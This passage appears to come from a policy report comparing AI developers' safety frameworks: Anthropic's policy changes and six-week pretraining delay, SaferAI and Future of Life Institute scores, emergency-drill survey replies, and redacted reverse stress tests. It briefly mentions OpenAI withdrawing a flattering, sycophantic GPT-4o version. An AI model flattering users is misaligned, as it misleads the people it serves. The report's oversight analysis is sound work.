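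The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a list of safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threat models, its safeguards and its view of the overall risk. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Readers may learn more from these reports than they could under the old policy, but a report that finds high risk doesn't automatically stop training or release.

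The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Google DeepMind was also judged to have in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Still, Anthropic's and Meta's own documents show the changes to their policies.

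Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if developers allow for the models they expect from competitors, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed slowing or pausing development, but the institute says their offers depend on well-funded companies in several countries stopping together, under terms everyone can check.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

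In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless slowed down alone, at least a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

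Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei would extend the training delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

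This is close to what Campos and colleagues recommend. The safeguards fell short of the standard for a stronger model, so the company delayed the training run until it could improve them. It also acted before training, when there was no new model to steal.

But Amodei's paragraph on the delay cites no published scenario, reverse stress test or risk estimate as a reason for it, and neither does Anthropic's announcement of version 3 when it drops the pause commitment. In September, Amodei (2026) had linked to Anthropic's economic scenarios when describing the dangers of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the essay's first reason for slowing down is how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Anthropic may have used scenarios privately in any of these decisions.

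The paragraph also doesn't state the standard, so an outsider can't tell in January whether Anthropic has met it or has simply decided to stop waiting. Anthropic could keep the details of its security secret and still publish the type of attacker it wants to withstand, along with an outside assessor's opinion on whether it can. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power to train them further. A published standard would make that suspicion easier to check.

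Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

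That estimate measures how much time the world gains, so it is only a partial test of the decision. The six-week delay could be worthwhile even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule, provided Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal. If security barely improves, the delay achieves little beyond the two or three days gained.

The AI Futures Project expects more from another of Anthropic's steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. However, Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*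 that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate.

Amodei wants the law to go further and require developers to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step, or a commercial release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power would be stronger than a capital requirement because a developer could not avoid a block by paying. Lifland supports the power but expects judgements about risk to be disputed, because the science of assessing these risks is too weak to settle them. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce that limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model was, but the limit would slow careful and careless developers alike.

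## How company practice compares with the proposals

Outsiders cannot watch a developer's scenario workshops, so to compare practice with the proposals they rely mostly on published documents and companies' written answers to questions. SaferAI, whose researchers also wrote some of the proposals, and the Future of Life Institute have each assessed many companies this way, and both gave low marks.

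### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, covers the 12 companies that published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. The scores therefore measure how closely companies follow that proposal.

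The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice, 25% for sparse information and 75% for substantial detail. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher assigned the initial scores, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

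| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk modelling (part of identification) | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | 26% | 29% | 49% |
| **OpenAI** | 33% | 32% | 18% | 35% |
| **G42** | 24% | 17% | 15% | 38% |
| **Meta** | 21% | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| **Microsoft** | 18% | 7% | 5% | 25% |
| **Amazon** | 18% | 11% | 11% | 21% |
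| **xAI** | 16% | 22% | 31% | 16% |
| **NVIDIA** | 16% | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| **Magic** | 11% | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| **Naver** | 10% | 7% | 4% | 18% |
| **Cohere** | 8% | 7% | 9% | 7% |

SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place.

Meta scores highest on risk modelling, at about 41%, because it publishes threat scenarios for the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its score is a weighted average of 50% for publishing risk models (weighted at 40%), 39% for its method (40%) and 25% for outside validation (20%). xAI is second, partly because it describes five steps by which AI could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon.

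One criterion, very close to what Koessler and Schuett recommended in 2023, is whether a company has a precise method for exploring risks, such as event trees, fault trees or fishbone diagrams. Meta scored 50%, Anthropic 25%, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10% each. The other eight companies scored zero. No company published likelihood or severity scores for its risk models, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody had identified before.

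Anthropic scored highest on governance and Cohere lowest. Meta scored only 15% on governance, although it led on risk modelling. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis would give only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet has a good way to set and measure a risk tolerance. Companies can improve governance with fewer new methods because they can copy more from each other. G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, Microsoft gives named executives responsibility for risks, OpenAI has a board committee, and NVIDIA promises "regular safety drills". However, some of the strongest promises come from companies that do not train the most capable models, and SaferAI's researchers suggest that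 such companies may be under less pressure to keep them.

Whether a company rehearses for emergencies has little effect on its overall score. Escalation procedures, where drills helped NVIDIA score 75%, count for about 1.6% of the total. Risk culture, which also covers drills, counts for about 0.8%.

By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published newer versions of these frameworks, while OpenAI's and xAI's were unchanged. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which contained the pause commitment that the company later removed. Meta's new framework covers loss of control, which SaferAI had criticised the old one for leaving out.

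Revisions can make a framework less clear. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who would review a bad result.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 index in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

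| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | B- | B |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C- |
| **Meta** | C- | D+ |
| **xAI** | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- |
| **Z.ai** | D- | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | F |

The governance grade covers only a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, so Anthropic's B gives little information about whether a bad test result would reach its chief executive. Risk ownership and independent oversight count towards the frameworks grade instead. Under that grade, the reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised its framework for giving the board no power over deployment. SaferAI found much the same contrast.

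Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second in both assessments. The assessments differ on Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separated by one percentage point. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute based its frameworks section on SaferAI's indicators and used some of SaferAI's evidence. But the institute's own experts assigned the grades, and they also saw newer versions of several frameworks.

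### Who reported a live drill

One survey question asked which parts of an emergency response companies had in place. They could tick any of five options:

- a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or restrict what a model can do
- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock rota
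- a 24-hour line of communication with government agencies for particular risks

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five options. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own answers and did not tick the drill. OpenAI described incident plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw models, which it had used in 2025 on the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic pointed to its published policies. The table of replies shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta, although both returned the survey.

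OpenAI's later statement to Axios also mentioned only discussions. Anthropic's answer doesn't settle whether it held the exercises it had pledged.

Z.ai's reply is also hard to interpret. The company has no published safety framework and received an F for governance. Its drill could have tested whether executives would withdraw a profitable model, or only whether engineers could restart a server. Still, a reader could not have guessed from a ranking based on documents that Z.ai was the company most likely to report a drill.

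### What this evidence can show

SaferAI's researchers checked whether a framework describes a practice, so a good score doesn't show that the practice works. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or it could break its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. A score could also be too low, since a company may do more in private than it publishes.

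OpenAI's survey answer illustrates a limit of self-reports. The company wrote that its incident response included "escalation thresholds and mechanisms". Yet in late May, while the institute was still collecting evidence, the early warning of the Hugging Face break-in failed to reach OpenAI's leaders. The answer may have accurately described OpenAI's procedures, but it didn't show whether staff would use them.

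Some answers deserve more trust because they don't flatter the company. When asked how far it had implemented its framework, for example, OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", about a year after publishing the current version. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", which outsiders can't check.

A blank cell in the survey tables is very weak evidence that a company has not held drills. Google DeepMind and Meta may have held drills and declined to discuss them, or their answers may have gone missing. The tables also appear to contain at least one copying mistake. Under a question about changes to a model after safety testing, OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's answer about a Google model.

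Better evidence would have to come from people with access to the companies. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard audit exists. The yearly audits in Illinois should eventually provide some better evidence.

### The cases side by side

The table puts the main company practices next to two of the proposals, the banks' exercise and the EU Code.

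| Case | Direction of reasoning | Owner | Governance breakdowns included? | Link to decisions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Central Bank's 2026 test** | Backwards from a set loss of capital | Each bank, with the loss set by the supervisor | No, the shocks were geopolitical | Supervisors raise weaknesses with each bank | Yes, as totals for 110 banks |
| **Koessler and Schuett's scenarios and fishbones** | Both | No single owner | Possible but not required | Left to the company | No company trial |
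| **STPA, as Mylius applied it** | Backwards from a loss | One or two analysts in a pilot | Yes, but not among senior leaders | None set | Yes, for a published safety case |
| **OpenAI's threat models** | Mostly forwards from a capability | Authors not named; an advisory group approves them | No | They shape safeguards, but leaders can overrule the group | Outlines and some test results |
| **OpenAI's 2023 drill pledge** | Forwards from an emergency | Preparedness team | Yes, pressure from business and culture | None set | None found |
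| **Anthropic's 2024 exercise pledge** | Forwards from an incident | Not named | Not mentioned | None set | None found |
| **Meta's threat scenarios** | Backwards from a catastrophe | Two named executives decide the rating | No | The rating determines the safeguards needed for release | Scenarios, ratings and some test results |
| **Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests** | Backwards from a false assumption | Not named | No | May inform a release | Case studies, mostly by other researchers |
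| **"Day after" planning** | Forwards from a disaster | Executives | Not reported | Aimed at Congress | Press reports only |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The company chooses | Research or product heads, with a separate executive monitoring them | Not required in the scenarios | The company judges the risk, and the Commission can intervene | Reports go to the AI Office |

None of the companies' methods has every feature needed for a reverse stress test of a developer. Meta's is the strongest at working backwards and at linking scenarios to decisions, but its scenarios leave out the executives who would make those decisions. OpenAI's pledge to run drills covered pressure on the company's own judgement, but the method worked forwards. Working backwards therefore doesn't guarantee that the analysis will include governance breakdowns. The scenarios also have to include the company's leaders, which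 even the proposals mostly don't do.

Every developer in the table chooses its own endpoints, unlike the banks, and none has published an endpoint in which its own managers mishandle a warning.

Results about models also affect decisions more directly than results about people. Meta's framework sets out what has to happen before release if a model passes a hacking threshold. If an exercise found that nobody knew whether a deputy could halt a launch, that finding would have no score, and none of the company methods in the table would attach a consequence to it. Companies also publish results about models more readily. They release test scores regularly, but OpenAI published its detailed account of how its own staff missed warnings only after a break-in at another company.

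### Secrecy and redacted summaries

A company has good reasons not to publish a full reverse stress test. A list of ways to steal its model and the control missing in each case would be very useful to a thief. Employees might also be less frank about their managers if they expected the public to read their comments.

Legal exposure is another reason not to publish, since a published scenario about executives who ignore a warning would be easier to use in court. SaferAI's researchers also note that it's still unclear what would count as breaking a framework under California's law.

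The usual answer is to publish a redacted summary. SaferAI's criteria already ask for one: companies should publish their risk models with dangerous details removed, along with the method, the experts involved and a list of scenarios. Meta and xAI scored highest on this, with 50% each. Calder, the invented developer, could publish something like this:

> In March we assumed that we had released a model above our own safety limit and worked back to the causes. Two testers, the head of safety and a director took part. We found three plausible routes, all involving our own procedures. We have closed two and will describe the third once we have closed it.

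An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but a customer or regulator would learn that the exercise took place, covered the company's own conduct and led to changes. They could also ask about the third route later.

Readers would still have to trust Calder's choice of what to remove. An outside assessor could help by stating whether the redactions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute quote a similar statement from METR, that OpenAI's review of one METR report led to no changes in "conclusions, takeaways or tone". But such arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. All 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

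Redaction addresses security concerns better than legal risk. Calder's lawyers might want to cut "our own procedures", which is the part outsiders most need. SaferAI's researchers reply that legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This argument is fair for promises but weaker for scenarios, because a company can avoid the exposure by never writing the scenario down. Publishing each weakness with its fix would reduce the legal risk, because the document would also show that the company had acted.

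A regulator could instead collect the full results in confidence and publish only aggregate figures, as the European Central Bank did. This would protect developers less well than banks. A figure of 20% would cover 22 of 110 banks but only one of five developers, and readers would probably guess which one. The regulator might have to limit its public report to weaknesses that several developers shared.
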